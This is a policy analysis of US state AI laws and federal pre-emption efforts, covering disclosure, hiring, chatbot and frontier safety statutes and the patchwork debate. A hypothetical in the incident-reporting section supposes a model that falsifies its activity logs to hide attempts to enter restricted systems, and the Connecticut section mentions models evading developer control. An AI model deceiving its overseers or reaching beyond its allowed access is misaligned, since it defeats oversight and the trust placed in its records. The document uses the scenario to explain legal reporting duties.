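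Utah has no cure period, but its law protects a business from enforcement if its chatbot identifies itself as AI at the outset and throughout the conversation, which is easy to do. The state's Division of Consumer Protection can fine a business up to $2,500 per violation, or ask a court to order the business to pay its gains from a violation to the people it injured. A business can't defend itself against a consumer protection claim by arguing that the AI made the unlawful statement. The law was due to expire in May 2025, but a 2025 amendment extended it to July 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*.

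In January 2026 Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, introduced a frontier bill, HB 286. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) used California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, and required much the same public safety plans. But it went further than any of the three frontier laws in two respects:

- Developers would have had to report any theft of a frontier model's weights, even if nobody had been hurt.
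- A large frontier developer whose chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors would have had to publish a child protection plan. This duty covered the developer's smaller models too, so it would not have lapsed when the chatbot ran on a model below the computing-power threshold.

The maximum penalty was $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

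A Utah House committee backed HB 286 on 27 January. On 12 February the White House sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called it "an unfixable bill" at odds with the administration's AI agenda. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was also pressing Fiefia to abandon it. According to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026), the House majority leader had the bill set aside days after the memo, and it never received a final vote. The memo may not fully explain this, since FastDemocracy's log of the bill's progress, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), shows that the House had already put it on hold on 5 February. House Speaker Mike Schultz said lawmakers would keep studying the bill.

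### Connecticut's omnibus act

A 2025 Connecticut bill passed the Senate but failed after Governor Ned Lamont, who feared it would hamper innovation, threatened a veto, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. Its successor, SB 5, combined many narrower measures. The Senate approved it 32–4 in April 2026, and Lamont signed it on 27 May.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) takes effect in stages. Since 1 October 2026, companies whose AI generates images, audio or video for more than a million monthly users have had to label the output with data on its origin, where feasible. From the same date, employers who notify the state of mass layoffs must disclose whether AI or another technological change played a part, according to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins. From 1 January 2027, companion chatbots must detect users who express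 suicidal thoughts and refer them to help. Operators must also take steps to stop the chatbots from having romantic conversations with minors or making them feel guilty for leaving. State officials must plan a regulatory sandbox and recommend legislation for it by January 2028.

Connecticut's hiring rules start on 1 October 2027. An employer that uses software as a substantial factor in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal must give the worker or applicant written notice before it decides. The notice must name the product and explain its purpose, what personal data it analyses, where the data came from and how the software will assess it. Unlike Colorado's law, these rules don't give people a right to an explanation afterwards or to human review. The developer must supply the information the employer needs, and can agree by contract to take over the employer's duties.

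One section of the act protects employees of frontier developers, using almost the same thresholds as California. By 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must set up an anonymous internal channel for warnings about catastrophic risk. Their senior officers must see the reports at least quarterly, except any that accuse them. The section adds little to what California already requires, because it doesn't make developers publish a safety framework or report incidents.

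Connecticut's version is also weaker in places. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes a model that evades its developer's control, unless the model also commits a cyberattack or a serious crime or helps with a weapon. The section bans policies and contracts that allow retaliation, so a company that punished someone without having such a policy or contract might argue that it had not broken the rule. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, a negligible amount for a large frontier developer.

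### How the designs differ

| | Colorado (SB 26-189) | Texas (HB 149) | Utah (disclosure law) | Connecticut (hiring rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 | 1 May 2024 | 1 October 2027 |
| Main demand on companies | Notice, explanation, human review | Avoid prohibited purposes | Disclose AI to customers | Notice before a decision |
| Who has duties | Developers and deployers | Developers and deployers | Businesses and professionals that use AI | Developers and deployers |
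| Unintended discrimination | Left to existing law | Not prohibited by this act | Not covered | Left to existing law; AI is no defence |
| Cure period | 60 days if a fix is possible; ends in 2030 | 60 days in every case | None | 60 days at the attorney general's choice, for violations up to the end of 2027 |

The choice between intent and effect matters most for discrimination. Companies rarely set out to build a biased system; more often, the system picks up bias from its training data. A law that requires intent doesn't cover that kind of bias, while one based on effects can hold a company responsible for bias it didn't know about. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed Colorado's 2024 bill, arguing that it is not always possible to tell what caused a discriminatory result or who was responsible. It wanted the state to strengthen its civil rights laws instead, and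 the 2026 act does rely on them.

Process duties, such as notices and assessments, are easier to enforce than a ban on harm, because an official can check whether a company sent a notice without proving why a decision went wrong. But a company can send every notice and still treat people unfairly. The duties can fall on developers, who can fix a fault once for all their customers, or on deployers, who may be the only ones able to see how the tool treats their own applicants. Colorado and Connecticut therefore make developers pass information on to deployers.

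Cure periods suit some of these duties better than others. Giving a bank 60 days to post a notice it forgot is reasonable, but a rejection is much harder to cure once the applicant has lost the apartment or job. Texas's cure period is especially generous because the state bans only deliberate discrimination, yet still gives a company 60 days to stop. In Colorado, the attorney general can skip the cure period for knowing or repeated violations. Connecticut's cure period will apply to the hiring rules for only their first three months.

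### One hiring tool in four states

Suppose a company sells employers in all four states a tool that ranks job applications. The tool was trained on records of past hires, most of whom were young, and it ranks applicants in their late fifties below equally qualified younger ones. Neither the company nor its customers intended this or knew about it. In November 2027, an employer in each state uses the tool and rejects a 58-year-old applicant.

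In Colorado, the applicant gets the most information. She learns beforehand that the employer uses such a tool, and within 30 days of the rejection she learns what part it played. She can correct her employment history if the tool had it wrong, but she can't demand a different score. She can also ask for a human review, which might get her the job if it is still open. The information she receives covers only her own case, so it wouldn't show that the tool ranks older people lower. If she finds that out some other way and sues under existing discrimination law, the court can divide the fault between the employer and the developer, and the developer can't claim that the employer misused the tool.

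In Connecticut, the applicant gets a notice before the decision but no explanation afterward. The state's employment discrimination law, which covers age, protects her better. SB 5 amended that law so that an employer can't defend itself by citing its use of the software. The state's human rights commission or a court may also consider whether the employer tested for bias, how recently and how well it did so, and how it responded to the results.

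In Texas, neither company has broken HB 149, because neither intended to discriminate. The employer doesn't have to tell the applicant about the tool. As Fisher Phillips' *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be Texas* points out, state law already banned intentional discrimination, so the act adds little for the applicant. If the developer later found the bias and kept selling the tool, the attorney general could use that as evidence of intent, though knowing about a result is not the same as intending it. The act's rule on disparate impact applies only to its own ban, so the applicant keeps any claims she has under other discrimination laws.

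Utah's disclosure law doesn't require anyone to tell the applicant about the tool, even if the legislature has extended the law past July 2027. The law covers AI that simulates conversation, and this tool only ranks applications. A chatbot that interviewed her would probably not be covered either. The duty to disclose AI use when asked once covered dealings with employees, but the 2025 amendment limited it to consumer transactions, as the law firm Alston & Bird explains.

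None of these AI laws requires anyone to test the tool for age bias before selling or using it. Colorado's 2024 act came closest, because its impact assessment might well have revealed the bias. The law that replaced it may discourage testing, since developers must disclose only the limitations they know about. Connecticut gives employers more reason to test, because good results, or a prompt response to bad ones, can help them if an applicant complains.

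## The patchwork problem and what it costs

Critics call two different situations a patchwork. A company that sells one hiring tool in Colorado, Connecticut, Texas and Utah must deal with four laws that have little in common, while a company that trains a frontier model faces three laws that share most of their wording. On 1 December 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, warned that inconsistent state rules can raise compliance costs, create legal uncertainty and make it harder to develop new technology, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026).

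The full argument for replacing state laws with a national one has five steps:

1. Many states are passing AI laws.
2. The laws differ.
3. The differences are costly.
4. The cost falls on small companies or slows innovation.
5. A single national rule would be better.

How well the argument holds up depends a good deal on what "differ" means.

### Four meanings of patchwork

- Laws conflict when obeying one means breaking another. If one state required developers to publish their safety test results and another banned publication, a developer with one public website could not obey both.
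- Laws diverge when they set different requirements that a company can meet together. If the requirements lie on one scale, the strictest governs, because a developer that reports an incident within 72 hours has also met a 15-day deadline. If they differ in kind, as Colorado's explanations and Connecticut's advance notices do, the company has to provide both.
- Laws duplicate each other when a company must do the same thing several times, such as filing one report with three states.
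- Uncertainty arises when companies can't tell which laws are coming. Colorado businesses had two years to prepare for risk policies and impact assessments that the legislature then dropped.

These problems have different remedies. Only a higher law or a court can settle a true conflict. States can reduce divergence by copying each other's laws, and duplication by accepting each other's forms. Uncertainty is harder to reduce, because a national law can change too. A long fight over whether Congress will override state laws adds to the uncertainty.

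Many of the duties in the three frontier laws duplicate each other and a few differ, but none appear to conflict.

### From 1,208 bills to two frontier laws

In March 2026 David Sacks, the White House AI czar, complained that the states were going "in fifty different directions" and cited 1,200 AI bills. The number is about right, but most bills never become law. In *2025 State of State AI Policy*, the tracking firm MultiState counted 1,208 bills and 144 enactments in 2025, up from 634 bills and 99 enactments in 2024.

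Even among the enacted laws, few directly regulate AI companies. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, reported that 26 of the 136 laws in an earlier MultiState tally for 2025 did so.

| AI legislation in the states, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Bills introduced | 1,208 |
| Bills enacted | 144 |
| Enacted laws that directly regulate AI companies (earlier tally) | 26 |
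| Enacted frontier safety laws | 2 |

Hayden also reviewed 276 state laws enacted from 2023 to 2025. They included 43 budget laws that paid for things like AI degree programmes and wildfire forecasting. Only 33 laws, or 12%, placed specific duties on developers or deployers, and those came from 12 states.

Counts of state AI laws vary because trackers define "AI law" differently. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that the Center on Technology Policy at New York University counted 159 for 2025, while *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) puts the figure at roughly 100. Arguments that depend on the exact number are therefore unreliable.

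The number of AI bills aimed at the private sector rose from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures in IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). By 1 July 2026, Brennen's centre had counted another 109 AI laws in 29 states. Illinois enacted the only new frontier safety law in 2026, though Connecticut also enacted a section on frontier developers' employees.

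Many states are legislating on AI, but few are doing so on frontier safety. Even a few laws can still impose a large burden if their reach is broad. California's SB 53 is one statute out of hundreds, but it applies to nearly every leading developer in the country.

### How far the laws differ

State laws that address the same concern can still impose different requirements on companies. Two legislatures equally worried about children using chatbots, for example, can require different age checks. Hayden's conclusion that the states are approaching a consensus is based on the concerns their laws share, such as safety, transparency and accountability, rather than on the requirements companies must meet.

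The complaint about a patchwork looks strongest for chatbots. Legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026 and enacted 14. Most of the new laws build on the ones California and New York passed in 2025, so they share a core of warnings and protections against self-harm. They differ beyond that core, and Brennen found that bills with Republican support were more likely to contain strong age verification and parental oversight. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) describes the result as an "increasingly fragmented compliance landscape".

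Lawyers disagree about how uniform the three frontier laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and treats them as a national standard in practice. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says that New York created "another unique state standard", and points to the state's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Both descriptions are accurate, because the laws' definitions and main duties match but their deadlines, fees and audits do not. Following one incident through all three laws is the easiest way to see whether those differences matter.

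### One incident in three states

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March 2028, engineers at a large frontier developer confirm that a model used inside the company has been falsifying its activity logs. The false logs hid the model's attempts, outside any test, to get into restricted systems. The engineers conclude that the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, which makes it a critical safety incident in all three states even though nobody has been hurt.

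The company must send four reports:

| Who must receive a report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| New York: the AI office in the Department of Financial Services | Thursday 9 March, 9 a.m. |
| Illinois: the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Thursday 9 March, 9 a.m. |
| Illinois: the attorney general | Thursday 9 March, 9 a.m. |
| California: the Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday 21 March |

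The company can write the report once. According to the statute's text in the legal database Counsel Stack, California's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The New York State Senate's text lists the same four items. Illinois defines an incident in almost the same words, so the same report should work there too.

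The start of the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois matters more than the paperwork, because it can come before the company is sure that an incident has occurred. If the engineers had enough evidence for a reasonable belief at 9 a.m. on the Friday before, the deadline passed on Monday, just as they confirmed the problem.

If the model also posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The three laws leave the choice of authority fairly open, so one call to a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction, perhaps the FBI, might satisfy them all. A cautious company would still send the four ordinary reports.

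A company can therefore comply everywhere by sending a single report to all four offices within 72 hours of first reasonably believing that an incident has occurred. It gives up the extra time that California allows, and it may report some events that turn out not to be incidents. California and New York both let it file an amended report later.

The procedure can't prevent duplicate enforcement. If the company missed every deadline, three attorneys general could each sue over the same failure to report. The maximum penalty for a first violation would be $1 million in each state, or $3 million in total. New York and Illinois can each seek up to $3 million for a later violation. The company would also have to answer follow-up questions from several agencies, possibly during a serious emergency.

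### What the cost estimates measure

Most figures quoted in this debate measure the wrong thing. Obeying any safety law costs money, including a national one. The cost of the patchwork is only the difference:

*Cost of the patchwork = cost of obeying all the state laws − cost of obeying one national law of equal strictness*

The total cost of state AI laws therefore doesn't show how much companies would save if Congress made the rules uniform. Part of any saving might come from weakening the rules, which is a separate choice.

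CCIA warned that inconsistent laws raise costs but gave no figure. People who want numbers often turn to state privacy laws, an older patchwork that is still growing. Four states enacted privacy legislation in 2026, according to *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (Jones, 2026).

In a well-known 2019 estimate, consultants working for California's Department of Justice put the initial cost of complying with the state's Consumer Privacy Act at up to $55 billion. They assumed a cost per company, from $50,000 for those with fewer than 20 employees to $2 million for those with more than 500, and multiplied it by the number of companies the act might cover. The estimate covers only one state's law, so it doesn't include the added cost of complying with a patchwork of different state laws.

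The other estimate, *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (2022), does address the patchwork. It was published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies. The paper assumed that all 50 states would pass privacy laws and estimated what each law would cost businesses outside its state. The total exceeded $1 trillion over ten years, including at least $200 billion for small businesses. Fifty separate laws was a worst case, and the total is sensitive to how many states one compliance programme can serve, which was three in the incident example.

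These numbers may be a rough guide to what broad AI laws could cost, since Colorado's act, like a privacy law, applies to ordinary businesses in many industries. They are of little use for the frontier laws, because those laws cover few companies. The law firm Akerman estimates that Illinois's SB 315 applies to perhaps a dozen.

A large frontier developer must by default send summaries of its internal-use risk assessments to three agencies every quarter, or 12 filings a year, while a national law might require only four. It must also file disclosure statements in New York and Illinois, pay a share of each agency's costs, and have lawyers track changes to three statutes. If all this came to $5 million a year, it would equal 1% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties, and far less for the leading developers. The largest unknown is the agency fees, which neither state's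 law fixes.

Illinois's annual audit will probably cost more than any of these filings, but a federal audit requirement would cost about as much. The audit adds to the cost of the patchwork only if several states require separate audits with different standards. That hasn't happened, though it could if California acts on its governor's recommendations without accepting Illinois's audits.

### Small companies and innovation

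Compliance costs tend to fall hardest on small companies because much of the work is the same at any size. Under the 2019 Californian estimates, a company with five employees would pay $10,000 per employee, compared with $400 for one with 5,000 employees. Small firms that sell AI chatbots or hiring tools in many states face the same problem. They are also least able to pay someone to follow 1,208 bills and work out which will pass.

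The concern about small businesses doesn't apply to frontier safety laws. The revenue test exempts smaller companies from most of the duties, and a start-up that builds a product on someone else's frontier model normally has none. This concern therefore supports harmonising the general AI laws and leaving the frontier laws as they are.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the broader case about innovation. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, he told Congress that "confusing and costly parochial AI policies" would handicap the country in its race with China. But OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, the strictest of the three frontier laws, throughout its passage. Large companies can have selfish reasons to back regulation, such as burdening rivals, so their support doesn't prove that the cost is trivial. It is, however, evidence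 against the idea that these laws are crippling the companies that must obey them.

Other parts of the industry opposed SB 315. CCIA warned that Illinois had no standards or qualified evaluators in place for the audits, and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress raised similar concerns. These objections are serious, since Akerman agrees that the market for AI safety audits is immature. But they would apply equally to the same requirement in a federal law.

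### Why the frontier laws are growing more alike

Legislatures copy each other. New York's original RAISE Act had its own test for which developers counted as large, and set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The March 2026 amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, as described in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls this a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states follow California's lead.

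States have changed the rules they copied from one another. Governor Hochul proposed California's 15-day deadline for New York, and legislators negotiated it down to 72 hours, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Illinois then adopted New York's 72-hour deadline and agency fees, and added the audit. So the frontier laws share a core that has become somewhat stricter with each state.

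Companies also make the laws more uniform by following the strictest rule everywhere. A developer publishes its safety framework online, where people in all 50 states can read it, and trains a model once for the whole market. Developers can't realistically leave the strict states. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois have about 20% of the country's population but 40% of the US market for AI, according to the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*. The article doesn't give the basis for the 40% figure.

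OpenAI has turned this process into a strategy it calls "reverse federalism". According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the company endorsed the three laws' shared framework as the foundation for a national standard in practice. Its chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told WIRED that OpenAI's AI policy now centres on getting a series of similar state laws passed. Under this strategy, enough large states pass matching laws that companies treat them as national, whether or not Congress acts, whereas usually Congress sets a national rule and the states work around it.

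The strategy also benefits OpenAI, which can press each legislature to start from a text the company already accepts. The strategy works only while legislatures keep to that text. New York's agency can add reporting requirements by regulation, and California's administration wants safety standards that go well beyond the shared framework. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set that forms a coherent compliance regime. That description is fair as of December 2026, but the states have no obligation to stay coordinated.

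This kind of uniformity doesn't satisfy all the critics, because some object to states copying each other as much as to variety in their laws. Thierer told Congress that Sacramento and Albany should not dictate AI policy for the whole country. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* warns that misguided mandates are spreading from state to state. This complaint conflicts with the patchwork one. If every state copied California word for word, the laws would no longer diverge, but people in Texas would live under rules that Californians chose. The objection is about who has the authority to make national policy, so evidence on compliance costs can't resolve it.

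### Federal-equivalence clauses

All three frontier laws contain a federal-equivalence clause, which lets a developer satisfy a state duty by meeting a comparable federal standard. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) sets out how the clauses work:

1. The state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's requirements.
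2. A developer that wants to rely on the federal standard files a declaration with the agency.
3. From then on, meeting the federal standard counts as meeting the state's. Falling short of it violates state law.

Akerman points out that the last rule might let a state attorney general enforce a federal standard that the federal government had chosen not to enforce.

The clauses differ in scope, and those in California and New York cover only the reporting of critical safety incidents. A developer would still have to meet both states' requirements for safety frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. New York also requires developers to send the state copies of their federal incident reports at the same time as they file them. California's clause has no such condition, so California might learn of an incident only if federal officials told the state.

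In Illinois the clause covers the whole act, but the conditions are harder to meet. According to Akerman, the federal standard must require equivalent incident reporting and independent audits, and must address catastrophic risk in a similar way. A federal law modelled on SB 53 would not qualify, because SB 53 does not require audits.

Suppose a federal agency required developers to report incidents within 15 days. California could designate that rule, but New York and Illinois probably could not, because 15 days is hardly equivalent to their 72-hour deadlines. The federal report would replace only California's, so the developer in the earlier example would still have to send four reports. The clauses would remove most of the duplication only if the federal standard were about as strict as the strictest state's and each agency chose to designate it, which none of them has to do. Companies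 that want relief therefore have a reason to lobby for a strong federal standard.

### The case for variety and the risk of a weak national rule

Support for a federal law extends well beyond the critics of state laws. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, said a federal approach would be the best way to regulate catastrophic risks, but that Congress's inaction left states no choice. He and the White House disagree about what the national rule should contain and what should happen to state laws in the meantime.

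One argument for letting states differ is that nobody yet knows which rules work. CSIS calls the states "laboratories of democracy" and argues that Congress should learn from their attempts. The strictest proposals, such as SB 1047's shutdown requirement, failed or lost their boldest provisions, while modest laws close to industry practice passed. Illinois's audits, which begin in 2028, will show whether enough competent auditors exist and whether their reports reveal anything that developers' own documents don't. If the audits prove useless, only one state will have made the mistake.

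Thierer rejects the comparison of states to laboratories when it comes to AI, and the comparison does have a weakness. If developers follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, none are left working under milder rules to serve as a comparison group. Congress could still learn whether the audits are practical and what they cost, but it would struggle to tell whether they made models safer.

States may also not be studying AI regulation carefully. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had set up committees on AI and that 18 had published reports. The reports focused more on AI's benefits than its risks, and their discussion of risks tended to be cursory. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) criticizes defenders of the American approach for treating fragmentation as a sign of democratic legitimacy when ordinary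 people often have no say over the systems that make decisions about them. This criticism is fair, but a single federal law would not by itself give people that say either.

The stronger argument against a quick national rule is that it might be weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that copying California's law would not be enough. Unlike New York's original bill, SB 53 doesn't require reasonable safeguards or forbid the release of unreasonably dangerous models. The group also wanted federal agencies to have the power to set minimum standards and update them as the technology changed.

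The effect of a national law would therefore depend largely on whether it was a floor or a ceiling. A floor sets minimum duties and lets states add to them. It would extend protection to states that have no AI safety law, but much of the duplication would remain because Illinois could keep its audit requirement and New York could keep its separate reports and fees. A ceiling bars state additions, so it would end the duplication. But only Congress could then correct a mistake in the law, such as a computing-power threshold that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below.

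## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress has not decided whether states may set stricter AI rules than federal ones, and as of early December 2026 no federal statute overrides the state AI laws. Since 2025, members of Congress and the Trump administration have tried to override them through legislation, an executive order and the courts.

### What can displace a state law

Unless the state repeals it, an AI law stays in force until one of three things happens:

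- Congress passes a statute that pre-empts it.
- A federal agency issues a rule that pre-empts it, using power that Congress gave the agency.
- A court blocks it, either because federal law pre-empts it or because it violates the Constitution.

An executive order can't override a state law by itself. It is an instruction from the president to federal officials, so it doesn't bind state legislatures or attorneys general. The president can tell the Justice Department to sue a state or ask an agency to start writing a rule, but the state law still applies in the meantime. If the president declared California's SB 53 void, a developer that failed to report a critical safety incident would still risk a state penalty.

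An agency's policy statement is also weaker than a rule. It explains how the agency reads a statute, and a judge can read the statute differently.

The federal government can also pressure states by offering grants only to those that drop certain laws. But Congress controls federal spending, so an agency can attach only the conditions that a statute permits.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. It would have barred states from enforcing most laws that specifically regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. States could still have enforced general laws that treat AI like any other technology, such as fraud laws, and laws that made AI easier to deploy. The moratorium did not replace the blocked state laws with federal safety rules.

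The Senate was considering the bill under a procedure that requires only a simple majority but limits bills to budget matters. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, therefore turned the moratorium into a condition on federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with him, then abandoned the deal and moved to delete the whole provision. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to delete it.

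That margin overstates the opposition to pre-emption, because Cruz and other supporters voted to delete the provision after the deal collapsed. Republican leaders considered adding pre-emption to the annual defence bill that autumn, but left it out.

### Executive Order 14365

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. In the text, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argued that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. He also objected that some states force developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate business outside their borders. He wanted Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would forbid conflicting state laws. Until it did, he gave federal officials five main tasks:

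- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The secretary of commerce had 90 days to publish a review naming "onerous" state laws. It had to identify any that make models alter truthful outputs, or that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.
- The Commerce Department had to make states with onerous laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies had to consider withholding discretionary grants unless a state agreed not to enforce such laws while it received the money.
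- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would pre-empt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices pre-empts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.

The FCC's standard could threaten SB 53 most directly, since SB 53 mostly requires reporting and disclosure. But the FCC's deadline is counted from the date the Commerce Department publishes its review, and it is doubtful whether Congress has given a communications regulator power over the safety of AI models.

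The order also directed two White House advisers to draft a law for Congress. Their draft must not propose pre-empting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, on computing and data-centre infrastructure (with an exception for general permitting reforms), or on states' own purchase and use of AI. The order allows other exemptions but doesn't mention catastrophic risk.

These exemptions limit only the advisers' draft, and the task force can still sue over a child-safety law. The White House said it wouldn't target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Yet in August 2026 the Justice Department supported a challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of real people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify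 ban*).

### What the order achieved

The order set a deadline of 11 March 2026 for the Commerce Department's review and broadband conditions, and for the FTC's statement. On 24 April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that none had been completed or publicly announced.

The broadband conditions affect $21 billion that is awaiting guidance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators on 22 April that he hoped to finish the guidance within two months, but a letter from Rep. McClain Delaney's office (2026) shows that members of Congress were still waiting for it on 11 June. House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) had already called any attempt to withhold the money over AI laws "blatantly unlawful", because Congress had set it aside for other purposes. They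 are political opponents of the administration, but the administration conceded the legal point in the order by limiting the conditions to what federal law allows.

The FTC published a proposed statement in July. Its argument, as described in Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) and PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*, runs roughly as follows:

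1. Federal law bans deceptive business practices.
2. A state law against algorithmic discrimination may push a developer to alter accurate outputs so that results are more even between groups.
3. If the developer does this quietly while advertising its system as accurate, it deceives its customers, even if it was only obeying the state.
4. The state law therefore conflicts with federal law, which pre-empts it to that extent.

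The third step is the weak point, because a developer that told its customers about the adjustment could usually obey the state law without deceiving anyone. That would remove most of the conflict. FTC officials used Colorado's AI act as their example (FTC, 2026), although Colorado had passed a replacement two months earlier. The argument hardly applies to SB 53, which doesn't require developers to change their models' outputs.

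Two civil liberties groups asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) argued that the agency can't pre-empt state AI laws that Congress has left alone. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) argued that the federal government can override the states only through legislation.

The order doesn't seem to have discouraged most legislatures. States introduced more AI bills in 2026 than the year before, some of them from Republicans, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's policy director, cited in an Associated Press story in ABC News. Illinois passed SB 315 almost unanimously. The administration probably had more influence over Utah's HB 286, but it relied on Republican Party loyalty, which would be of little use in the California or New York legislature.

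### The House and Senate drafts of 2026

In a later "national policy framework", the administration urged Congress to pre-empt state AI laws that conflicted with its approach. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". It would also have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

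The 269-page draft also required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Illinois requires audits less often. So the draft would have displaced the state frontier laws but kept much of their substance, and extended audits to developers that operate outside Illinois.

Laws about how businesses use AI, such as Connecticut's rule on notices to job applicants, would probably have survived. It is less clear whether a law requiring chatbots to recognise suicidal users would have. A state could have argued that it was regulating a service, while the company could have argued that it had to train the model differently to comply. Courts would have had to settle many such disputes, possibly for much of the three years.

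House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. The Associated Press reported strong criticism from key members of both parties, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The time limit still mattered, because it would have returned power to the states after three years unless Congress acted again.

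Senators were discussing a stronger federal law by September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

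The main negotiators were Cruz, Senate majority leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models, but who would run the tests was still in dispute. The negotiators had published no text, so it was unclear which state laws would survive.

None of the state frontier laws includes a duty of care or a power to block a release. A federal law with both could protect the public better than the state laws it displaced, provided the agency in charge enforced the duty and used the power. If the agency never blocked a dangerous model, the public might be worse off than under the state laws.

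| Federal measure | State laws it would stop | What states would keep | Federal duties in exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI-specific regulation, for ten years | General laws, and laws that make AI easier to deploy | None |
| Executive Order 14365, 2025 | None by itself | Everything, until Congress, a valid agency rule or a court says otherwise | None by itself |
| House draft, June 2026 | Laws targeting AI model development, for three years | Probably most laws on how businesses use AI | Risk disclosure and audits twice a year |
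| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, with the scope unpublished | Unknown | Duty of care and federal power to block models |

### Negotiations after the midterms

Congress did not pass either draft before the November elections. In late September, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections concerned electricity costs.

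Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026), published by the legal publication Lawfare, predicts that the result won't end the patchwork but could bring a federal standard. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any bill must also survive a possible veto from a president who wants light regulation. Londono sees this as a chance for a modest law.

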